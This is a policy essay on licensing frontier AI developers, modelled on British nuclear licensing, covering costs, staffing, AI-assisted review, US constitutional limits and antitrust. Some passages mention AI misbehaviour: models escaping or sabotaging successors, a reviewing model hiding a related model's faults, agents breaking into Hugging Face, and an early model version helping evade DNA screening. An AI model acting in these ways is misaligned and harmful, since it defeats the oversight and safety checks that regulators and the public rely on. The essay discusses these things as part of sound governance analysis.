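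If the regulator lowered the licensing threshold tenfold a year to keep up with a dangerous capability, a $450,000 project could need a licence within two years, and the regulator would be dealing with universities and small start-ups. It would be more practical to license the largest developers based on their spending, and to require only notice and a quick test above a lower computing threshold. A small developer would then need a licence only if its model turned out to be dangerous.

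### Arguments about the bomb and arguments about the power station

Many critics think nuclear comparisons mislead people about AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) writes that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over at least fifty others. She thinks it is misdirecting policy, though she finds one part of it helpful. An American president can launch nuclear weapons alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model that might harm millions of people, although the harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it.

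AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI also has no scarce ingredient like plutonium that a group of countries could withhold. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them and rivals will learn to make them. Finally, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves.

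In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) add that governments can separate peaceful nuclear power from bomb-making because a power station doesn't need weapons-grade uranium. The same AI model, however, might help one user design a medicine and another a nerve agent. They also note that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two.

Much of nuclear governance is meant to keep weapons from spreading. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's visits to civil plants, which serve this purpose. A plant could pass one of these inspections and still fail a safety inspection by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

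The objection about gradual value hardly affects civil licensing, which already deals with degrees of hazard. Gibbons' point about lone decisions supports licensing, since a hold point would take the final decision away from one chief executive. AI Frontiers recommends the US Food and Drug Administration as a better model, and that agency must approve a new drug before companies can sell it. Klyman and Piliero want governments to consider requiring risk assessments in secure facilities before companies deploy advanced models. These critics reject the nuclear weapons treaty system as a model for AI, but some of their alternatives are fairly close to licensing.

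Three of their objections do count against an AI licence. A regulator cannot license a peaceful version of a general-purpose model, so the safety case has to cover malicious use as well as accidents. Without a scarce ingredient, the regulator will find it harder to spot unlicensed developers. And although Klyman and Piliero think controls on computing could limit who builds the leading models, they expect it to be nearly impossible to stop the models from spreading afterwards.

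### Licensing the companies that get there first

A licence can still do a lot before a capability spreads. If a company used a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matched it four to seven months after the release, the capability would exist for seven to ten months before anyone could download it. Throughout that period, it would mostly be in the hands of a few licensed companies. Raschka's figures leave out the internal period because they count from the first public release.

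AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. They need that time because GLM-5.3 has turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If a regulator had learned from a hold point that such models were coming, it could have told software companies to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. AI Frontiers similarly thinks export controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot stop it.

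The value of that time depends on the type of danger. If the main worry is that a model will escape or sabotage its successor, the most capable models matter most, and licensing a handful of leading companies would cover those models when they were newest and least understood. If the main worry is that criminals will misuse a model, a licence mainly delays the problem, and governments would have to use the delay to fix software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare for attacks.

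The government also needs jurisdiction over the leading companies. The strongest public models in December 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so an American licence could cover their training and internal use. A British licence could cover only what they did or sold in Britain. If a company in another country took the lead, an American licence could likewise cover only what that company did or sold in the United States.

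## What nuclear licensing costs and whether an AI regulator could keep pace

Even a licence limited to a handful of leading AI companies would be a mistake if it made their work much slower and hardly any safer. Critics think British regulation has had roughly this effect on nuclear power. In 2025 the prime minister asked the economist John Fingleton to review the system. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), published that November, he and four colleagues called Britain "the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects" and said they thought regulation was central to the problem.

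### How a flexible system became cautious

Some of the taskforce's complaints had little to do with site licences. For example, a single defence project could face as many as six regulators, with none in the lead. On safety, the taskforce mainly objected to how people apply the legal test of reasonable practicability. It thought licensees and ONR had come to focus on making risks "as low as" possible and neglect what was "reasonably practicable".

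Its clearest example is a target for the radiation that people living near a nuclear site receive in normal operation. British regulators treat a one in a million chance of death per year as broadly acceptable. The standard model of radiation harm assumes that each sievert of exposure adds a 5% chance of fatal cancer, and that smaller doses carry proportionately smaller risks. The dose that matches the acceptable risk is therefore

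0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts,

or 0.02 millisieverts a year. The legal limit for a member of the public is 50 times higher. An average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

ONR tells its inspectors that they need not examine a safety case further once the dose is below this target. A licensee can stop at a higher dose if it shows that further cuts would not be reasonably practicable, but Fingleton found that licensees rarely make that argument because they fear delay and damage to their reputations. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so it also has little financial reason to resist.

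ONR's guides were supposed to help inspectors use their judgement, but they had similarly become almost prescriptive rules. One company told the taskforce that it had turned down modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike the idea, though the regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked about it.

Safety cases grew longer too. The licensee is supposed to write them for its own use, but the taskforce found that repeated technical reviews had inflated them. The government later complained that consultants wrote them "to tick boxes for regulators". This is a serious criticism of the British model, because paying someone else to write a safety case may not help a company understand its own plant.

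The main text of the taskforce's report does not directly cite the responses the taskforce received or the evidence behind its case studies, partly because the taskforce wanted people to speak openly. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how typical the examples are. But Fingleton's explanation, that the system punishes failure and cannot reward success, is plausible, and an AI regulator would probably face the same incentives.

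AI companies have very different incentives from nuclear licensees. A developer racing its competitors would lose money every week it spent on a pointless safeguard, so it would be much quicker to challenge the regulator. Too much argument from companies might therefore be a bigger problem for an AI regulator than too little.

### Which costs come from the licence

Hinkley Point C shows how hard it is to say what licensing costs. British regulators spent about five years assessing the reactor design before approving it in December 2012. ONR had licensed the site the month before. EDF then spent almost four years arranging the money and negotiating with the government before it finally committed to the investment in September 2016.

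In 2016 EDF expected Hinkley Point C to cost £18 billion. By January 2024 its estimate was between £31 billion and £34 billion in 2015 prices. Stuart Crooks, who ran the project, said British regulations had required 7,000 changes to the design, with 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. Regulation clearly added to the cost, but much of the overrun seems to come from the design and the difficulty of building it. EDF's reactor of the same type at Flamanville in France, under a different regulator, went from an estimated €3.3 billion to about €13 billion and started 12 years late.

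The UK government also blames lost skills. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the government's response to the review, notes that 22 years passed between the first chain reaction at Sizewell B and the start of work at Hinkley Point C. Many skilled workers retired, changed industry or went abroad in that time, and Britain had to train new ones.

Delay then adds to the cost through interest. Suppose a company borrows £20 billion at 9% a year and spends it evenly over eight years. It will owe about £9 billion in interest by the time the reactor starts. If the same work takes 12 years, it will owe about £15 billion. The accounts record the extra £6 billion as a finance cost, whether a regulator, a planning dispute or a bad weld caused the delay.

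| Source of cost | What happened in nuclear power | Whether an AI licence would bring it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety licensing | Long safety cases, very low dose targets, and fresh checks of parts that foreign regulators had already approved | Yes, if guidance hardens into rules |
| Planning and environmental law | Overlapping assessments for each new station, and caution caused by the risk of court challenges | Mostly no, since the licence would not decide where to build data centres |
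| Finance | Years of interest before the reactor earns anything | Partly, as lost sales during a review |
| Construction and skills | A 22-year gap in building | No, although the regulator would also struggle to find experts |

An AI licence would therefore avoid some of the largest nuclear costs. A legislature has the most direct control over the costs that the two kinds of licence would share. For example, it could set deadlines for decisions and require the regulator to compare the cost of each safeguard with its benefit.

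### Reform in Britain and the United States

The British government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle, and in March 2026 it promised to carry them out by the end of 2027 if Parliament's timetable allowed. It plans to create a Nuclear Commission to settle disputes between regulators. It will also define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, so companies would know more about the size of k, the number of times a safeguard's cost must exceed its benefit before they can refuse it. The government says this is not deregulation, and it is keeping the legal dose limits and the standard model of radiation harm.

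ONR has begun to change how it works. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a barristers' summary from 39 Essex Chambers in August, reports that ONR had updated its licensing guidance and started working with other regulators so that one of them could lead each project. ONR was also consulting on new versions of its principles for assessing safety cases, which it expected to publish in December. None of the changes made so far amounted to the "radical reset" that Fingleton wanted. 39 Essex Chambers expects the larger reforms to make ONR accept some risks that might now stop an application.

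The most debatable reform would give ONR a legal objective to support economic growth, climate policy and national security. The argument for it is that delay also does harm. One Hinkley Point C reactor could generate about 12 terawatt-hours a year, and producing that much electricity from gas would emit about 4.8 million tonnes of carbon. Regulators can't count those emissions when they decide whether a safeguard is worth a year's delay. But an inspector who has to promote growth may find it harder to stop a project that ministers want.

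According to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, US executive orders in 2025 gave the White House budget office oversight of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rulemaking. The orders also required the commission to set shorter licensing timelines and to consult the defence and energy departments about radiation limits. AI Now thinks both departments lack the relevant experience and have reasons to want reactors quickly.

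Some of the hurry comes from AI companies, which want nuclear power for their data centres. *Fission for Algorithms*, written for AI Now by the safety specialists Guerra and Khlaaf, warns that governments are discarding long-established safety rules without a tested replacement. It also warns that officials who treat AI as a national security race may exaggerate the benefits of faster construction and so expose the public to more radiation. The report came out before Fingleton finished his review, and its criticism applies more strongly to the American reforms than to the British ones. Its concern about regulators' independence also applies to AI, since a government that wants to win an AI race could put the same pressure on an AI regulator.

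### Whether licensing has kept people safe

In October 1957 a fire at a government-run reactor at Windscale, in Cumbria, spread radioactive material across England and into Europe. Parliament passed Britain's first nuclear licensing law two years later. British power reactors have since run for a combined total of more than 1,600 years without a large release of radiation, and Fingleton called the sector's safety record excellent.

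This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 1,600 reactor-years without such an accident let us be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 500 reactor-years. Nuclear engineers aim for a far lower rate, and the record can't show that they have achieved it. It also can't show how much licensing contributed, since good designs and careful operators would have prevented many accidents anyway. Fingleton can't prove from the same record that a cheaper system would be equally safe.

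In 2005, staff at Sellafield's THORP reprocessing plant found that a broken pipe had been leaking for months, releasing about 83,000 litres of acid containing dissolved nuclear fuel. A steel-lined chamber held the liquid and nobody was hurt, but a court fined the operator £500,000 for breaching its licence. Staff had not noticed the leak in time, despite the licence. The chamber did prevent a much worse accident, and a safety case is supposed to make companies provide second barriers like it.

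Licensing may also protect an industry from the damage its worst member could do to it. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes this argument. It cites statistical analysis that linked the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl in 1986, countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear power stations. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed it.

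These figures probably overstate the effect of the accidents. American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they expected, and oil prices collapsed in the same year as Chernobyl. Still, the accidents almost certainly had some effect. The NRC had licensed Three Mile Island, so licensing does not guarantee that an industry will avoid such an accident.

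A company acting alone has too little reason to prevent an accident of this kind. Suppose a disaster would cost ten equally large AI companies $1 trillion of future business between them, and one of them could cut the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points by spending $300 million. The industry would gain $1 billion on average, but the company's share would be only $100 million, so it would not pay for the safeguard. A licence that required the safeguard would leave the companies better off as a group.

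AI might survive a disaster better than nuclear power did, because so many people and businesses already use it. The break-in at Hugging Face did not stop developers from releasing new models. CNAS is also wary of heavy-handed rules based on speculative fears, so it does not argue for a nuclear-style licence.

### Staff, money and legal powers

Fingleton counted 36 licensed or authorised nuclear sites in the UK, most of which ONR regulates. In the mid-2020s ONR had roughly 700 staff and spent a little over £100 million a year, or about 20 people and £3 million per site. It recovers nearly all of this from the companies it regulates, mainly by charging them for its inspectors' time. A licensee can't reduce its bill by threatening to switch regulators, as it might with a private auditor.

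Britain and the United States already have government bodies that test frontier models, but neither body is a regulator. The table's figures for them date from 2024 and 2025, and both bodies may have grown since.

| | ONR | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 700 staff | Over 100 technical staff | Much smaller than AISI |
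| Money | Over £100 million a year, mostly from licensees | About £66 million a year, from the government | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 |
| Pay | Too low for some specialists, according to the government | Up to £145,000 for technical staff | Mostly limited by a federal cap of just under $200,000 |
| Power to stop work | Yes | No | No |

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within a government department. Its staff can clearly test the most capable models. For the study, they built an imitation company network without deliberately planting a way in, and both Astra models broke into it with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The network was the hardest AISI had built, so its staff will now need a harder one, whereas ONR's inspectors rarely have to replace their tests so soon.

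Staffing is not the main obstacle for an AI regulator. Suppose six companies each develop four new models a year, each model has three hold points, and each hold-point decision takes ten specialists 15 working days. That is 10,800 working days a year, or about 49 people. Another four officials per company could handle modifications, which brings the total to 73. Doubling that to allow for managers, lawyers, inspectors and people who build new tests gives about 150 staff. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $60 million a year, or $10 million per company. That is 1% of research spending for a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research, the level at which Ball and Ramakrishnan would start to regulate.

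Finding 150 people who are good enough would be much harder. Frontier developers can pay senior researchers several times what a government normally offers. The UK government admits that pay for specialist nuclear regulators has not kept up with the skill the job requires, and has promised to improve their pay. An AI regulator funded by fees could more easily offer high salaries, as some American financial regulators do, but a legislature would have to exempt it from ordinary government pay scales.

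A shortage of experts would affect the quality of decisions as well as their speed. Fingleton found that nuclear regulators and licensees who lack experienced people tend to become overcautious. An official who can't tell whether a safeguard works will usually ask for another one. A legislature that underfunded the regulator to keep licensing cheap could easily end up with slower and stricter licensing than it wanted.

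Private testers already work to much tighter timetables than ONR. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone misuse biology. SecureBio got access on 26 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio found that an early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused to help evade screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Fast testing can find faults, although SecureBio tested for only one kind of danger and did not have to judge a whole safety case.

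### Whether AI could speed up the review

A regulator short of experts could use AI models for some of their work. A model could check whether every claim in a long safety case has evidence behind it, whether the numbers are consistent across chapters, and whether the developer's tests give the same results when someone else runs them. Fingleton wants nuclear safety experts to use AI more, and the government plans to fund tools for this.

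Guerra and Khlaaf object to using language models to write nuclear licensing documents. Engineers who write a safety case have to work out why the plant is safe, compare different designs and explain their reasoning to others. If a model writes the document, the company may get a licence without doing that thinking. A small mistake could also have catastrophic consequences. Their objection is a strong argument against letting an AI developer's model write the developer's safety case, but a weaker one against a regulator using a model to look for mistakes, as long as people still read the case and make the decision.

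The best evidence on whether models can judge safety arguments comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested the slightly different task of telling good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. An AI model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

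The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Other human researchers would have agreed on an estimated 77%. Someone flipping a coin would score at least as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time, and the best of ten people flipping coins would do so about a third of the time. Baig and colleagues tested several models and most scored close to chance, so Fable 5's score may be due to luck.

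Being good at other tasks did not seem to help. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. But the test has too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

The researchers also did poorly before discussion, agreeing with each other only 53% of the time. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators confirmed that people agreed more often than chance only after they had discussed the proposals, and only when they were strongly confident. The models had no such discussion. He suggested it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. A regulator could likewise have its reviewers score a safety case separately and then debate it.

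In the same discussion, the benchmark's creator expected models to get much better at judging research whose results are easy to measure, because developers can more easily build tests for that kind of judgment and train models to do well on them. It was uncertain how far that skill would carry over to harder questions. Safety cases raise many of these harder questions, and a reviewer who wrongly accepts a safety case may not find out for years.

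Judging a safety case also differs from the task in *TASTE*. A reviewer has to decide whether one argument is good enough, which is harder in some ways than choosing the better of two. But a safety case includes test results and describes a system that already exists, so a reviewer has more to check than someone guessing which research will turn out well. A low score on *TASTE* therefore doesn't show that models would be useless to a regulator, but it is a good reason not to let them decide whether a safety case is adequate.

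A regulator could test this more directly by planting faults in old safety cases and asking both people and models to find them. It might remove a piece of evidence, miscalculate a probability or assume that two safeguards are independent when they are not. If models found 95% of the arithmetic mistakes but only 20% of the bad assumptions, officials could leave the arithmetic to the models and spend their own time checking the assumptions.

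The regulator would also have to choose its models carefully, because the strongest ones come from the companies it would regulate. A model might share the blind spots of a closely related model it was reviewing, or even hide that model's faults. The regulator could give each safety case to models from at least two rival developers, run them on its own computers and plant faults without warning to test whether the models catch them. It would still depend on the industry for its tools, so it should keep enough human experts to review the most dangerous models without AI.

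## Legal and competition objections to an AI licence

A fast and well-staffed AI regulator could still lose in court. An American developer could argue that requiring a licence to train or release a model restricts free speech, or that Congress never gave the regulator the power to require one. British courts could not overturn an Act of Parliament that required a licence on either ground, but the British government does not want such an Act. In both countries, a licence might also protect the largest developers from competition.

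### Whether releasing a model is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", which stop people from speaking until an official agrees. If releasing a model counts as speech, a hold point before release could be a prior restraint. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) considers a model's code, weights and outputs separately.

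Mark thinks the First Amendment probably protects the code that trains and runs a model, because engineers write, read and discuss it. The main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protected his source code, which people can read, but did not extend this to object code, which is meant for machines. The court later withdrew the opinion, which weakens it as a precedent.

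Weights are more like object code, since nobody expresses an idea by choosing trillions of numbers one at a time. Mark expects courts to protect a model's outputs as the user's speech, not the model's. When Mark wrote the analysis, the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether software or a language model's output was speech. MIRI's technical governance team, which published the analysis, calls it a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise.

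Some lawyers think the First Amendment gives developers much stronger protection. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that courts should apply their most demanding test to rules aimed at these models. The argument starts from a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about users' posts as editorial judgement, like a newspaper's. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, extends this to developers' choices of training data, alignment goals and guardrails. That would create a legal problem for a licence, because a safety case has to justify those same choices. If a regulator told a developer to exclude instructions for making viruses from its training data, the developer could compare this to an official editing a newspaper.

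Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes the narrower argument that the government may restrict model weights because of what they do, as courts have repeatedly allowed even with source code.

The distinction between speech and conduct makes some hold points easier to defend than others. A chatbot's answer to a political question looks like speech, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing something closer to burglary. The hold point before internal deployment should be the easiest to defend, because a developer that gives a new model access to the company's code is not publishing anything, while the hold point before public release would be harder to defend.

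### The safeguards a licence would need

Mark thinks a licence could survive even if the First Amendment applies. If a court treated it as an administrative form of prior restraint, the law would need four safeguards from cases on matters such as film censorship and permits for marches. British nuclear licensing would do badly on most of them. The table's comparison is illustrative.

| Safeguard | British nuclear licensing | What an American AI licence might need |
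|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Arrangements must be "adequate", which ONR's handbook does not define | Published tests and thresholds |
| A prompt decision | ONR typically advises licensees to allow about three months | A deadline in the law |
| Review by a court | Judicial review, but no statutory appeal for a rejected applicant | A fast route to court |
| The government must justify a refusal | The licensee must show that its plant is safe | Evidence from the regulator that the model is dangerous |

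The last safeguard conflicts with the main principle of a safety case, that a system counts as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. But in a 1990 case about licences for adult businesses in Dallas, the three justices behind the leading opinion did not require that safeguard. They reasoned that the city was checking applicants' general fitness rather than judging each film, and that a business that cannot open without a licence has a strong reason to sue. By that reasoning, a licence for the developer would be easier to defend than a consent for each model.

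The safeguards may be unnecessary if the licence ignores the content of speech. A test of whether a model can escape from an isolated machine is probably content-neutral. The government would then have to show only that the test served an important interest, and courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as such interests.

A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon depends on the content of the model's output, so the government would have to show that the licensing rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government rarely succeeds at this, but Mark thinks it could here. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof that they were about to attack the United States. Mark thinks AI-assisted biological weapons fit this precedent, but that some courts may find the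 risk of losing control of AI too abstract. The incidents of 2026 have since given the government more concrete evidence.

Safety training can also change a model's political slant, so critics could argue that a compulsory test censors speech as a side effect. A regulator could reduce this risk by testing for a short list of dangerous abilities and letting the developer choose how to limit them.

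Laws that require developers to publish safety information instead of obtaining a licence, including California's SB 53, can also face First Amendment challenges, according to Lawfare.

### Why Congress has to be explicit

Developers could also argue that a regulator had exceeded its powers. Under the "major questions doctrine", an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to rule that general authority to regulate power stations' emissions did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country from coal towards other energy sources. In 2024 the court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

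Mark has no doubt that AI licensing would raise a major question, and finds no agency with the authority to introduce it. NIST, which houses CAISI, can write voluntary standards but cannot enforce them. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report large training runs. Mark thinks the Act is a poor basis for restricting releases, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence. According to MBHB's *Constitutional Collision*, the Trump administration's national AI framework will have to withstand the same kind of challenge.

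A statute that created a licensing authority, as Schiff's MONITOR bill would, should answer most of this objection, though Congress would still have to describe the authority's powers fairly precisely. Parliament lets ONR attach any licence condition it considers necessary or desirable for safety, but a developer would probably sue if an American regulator used such broad wording to control internal deployment. Congress gave the NRC nearly as much freedom and courts have accepted it for decades, but today's Supreme Court is more suspicious of agencies.

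The normal process for writing rules is also slow. By Mark's figures, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and a second White House review can take 90 more, for a total of up to eight months after drafting. The steps for approving a new request for information from companies add up to nearly nine months. Mark wants Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these procedures. The regulator could then keep its rules up to date with new models, but the public would lose a chance to object to those rules.

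Some people want a private body to examine AI models before release, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects on constitutional grounds. Courts generally want a government agency to keep control of such bodies. In 2024, for example, an appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm until a federal agency had reviewed the decision. A private body could therefore test a model, but the government should make the final decision to refuse a licence.

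### Britain has the power but no bill

Parliament could create an AI licence as it created the nuclear one, by passing an Act that makes it a crime to train or release certain models without a licence and lets a regulator attach conditions. A court could declare that the Act breached the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Act would stay in force unless Parliament changed it. The convention expressly allows states to license broadcasters and cinemas. A developer could still ask a court to review the regulator's individual decisions.

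The government has not introduced a frontier AI bill. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. A few days later, the Cabinet Office announced security measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), these included changes to legislation and a new system for responding to incidents.

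The government then proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. This power would be weaker than a licence, because developers would not need permission before releasing a model.

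*Guardrails for growth*, published by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British AI policy. For example, the government has no legal power to demand access to models or halt their deployment, and developers have no duty to report incidents or produce safety evidence before release. ONR's regulation of nuclear sites includes close equivalents of all four powers and duties. The committee also suggested giving developers a legal duty to prevent harm.

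On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law and said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He mainly worried that Britain might lose access to the best models, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become normal. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, thinks Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

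Reynolds's objection has some force because a foreign developer, unlike a reactor in Somerset, can leave Britain. But a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, 4% of them in Britain, would give up $2 billion a year by leaving, far more than a licence is likely to cost in fees and paperwork. It would be more likely to hold back its newest model for a few months than to leave. AISI could still lose the early access it needs to do its work if that happened.

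### Whether a licence would protect the biggest developers

Large companies can usually afford a licence more easily than small ones, so they may welcome it as a barrier to competitors. Critics suspected this motive when Altman asked for licensing in 2023. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues that heavy compliance costs keep out small firms, which cannot easily absorb the fixed cost of lawyers and paperwork. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be minor for a leading developer but would take half of a small firm's $20 million research budget.

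There is some evidence from nuclear power that licensing costs can limit competition. The American company NuScale spent more than $500 million applying for approval of a small reactor design, a sum few start-ups could raise. But reactors are so expensive to build that the industry would have few companies even without licensing.

It is easy to overestimate how much licensing reduces the number of new firms, as banking shows. More than 100 new banks opened in the United States in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis, and hardly any did in the years after regulators tightened the rules. Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without the new rules, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak.

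The simplest reply to the competition objection is to exempt small developers. A licence required only above $1 billion in annual research spending would not apply to most start-ups. It might still discourage a growing company from crossing the threshold, though the fees alone would give a company of that size little reason to stay below it.

Licence fees can also depend on a developer's size. If six developers paid for a $60 million regulator in proportion to their research budgets, a company with 1% of the combined budget would pay $600,000 instead of $10 million under an equal split. In the United States, a small company can already get the fee waived on its first application for a medicine. But a developer would still have to pay its own staff to write safety cases, which might cost more than the fee.

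Grading duties by hazard would reduce that cost for developers of less dangerous models. It would not help a small company that built an unusually dangerous model, nor should it, because a virus designed with that model's help would be just as deadly as one designed with a large company's model.

Incumbents would still have another advantage. A regulator that approves work faster for companies with a good record, as ONR does, will tend to approve existing developers first. Existing developers might also receive provisional licences while a newcomer had to spend a year proving its procedures. The law should therefore offer newcomers the same provisional licence, with closer supervision at first.

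### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Developers that try to slow down together without a law may violate antitrust rules. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress for safety. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly supported it.

Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that an agreement to improve AI more slowly would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

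The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs treat this exchange as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

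A genuine concern for safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

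Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation the law already allows. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of antitrust action may deter even useful joint testing and information sharing, and surveys possible legal protections. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help.

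An antitrust exemption looks politically difficult. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. By September, Hawley was saying there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse.

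### Whether a regulator would remove the antitrust problem

Duties imposed by a regulator would remove much of the antitrust problem. Section 1 applies to agreements, and a company that waits because the law requires it has not made an agreement with its rivals. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1986 to uphold rent control in Berkeley, California, although landlords who fixed rents among themselves would have broken the law. The plaintiffs in the AI case point out that no agency compelled the slowdown, which suggests that their claim would be much weaker if one had. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts preferred regulation in advance to an exemption, on the grounds that developers lack the incentive to prevent the dangers themselves.

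A licence would probably protect developers from competition law only for conduct the regulator requires. If the regulator required a 45-day review and the developers agreed among themselves to wait 90 days, the extra 45 days would still be their own agreement.

Goal-setting rules carry a particular risk of collusion because each developer writes its own arrangements for meeting them. If developers met to decide what counted as adequate, they could settle on a low standard or agree to delay an expensive safeguard. The regulator should judge each company's arrangements separately and publish its own guidance on good practice.

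Developers could still share what they learn about accidents. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares lessons among them, while the NRC sets the binding rules. The operators do not use the institute to agree on how much electricity to sell. AI developers could similarly exchange reports of escaped agents and leave decisions about the pace of releases to the regulator.
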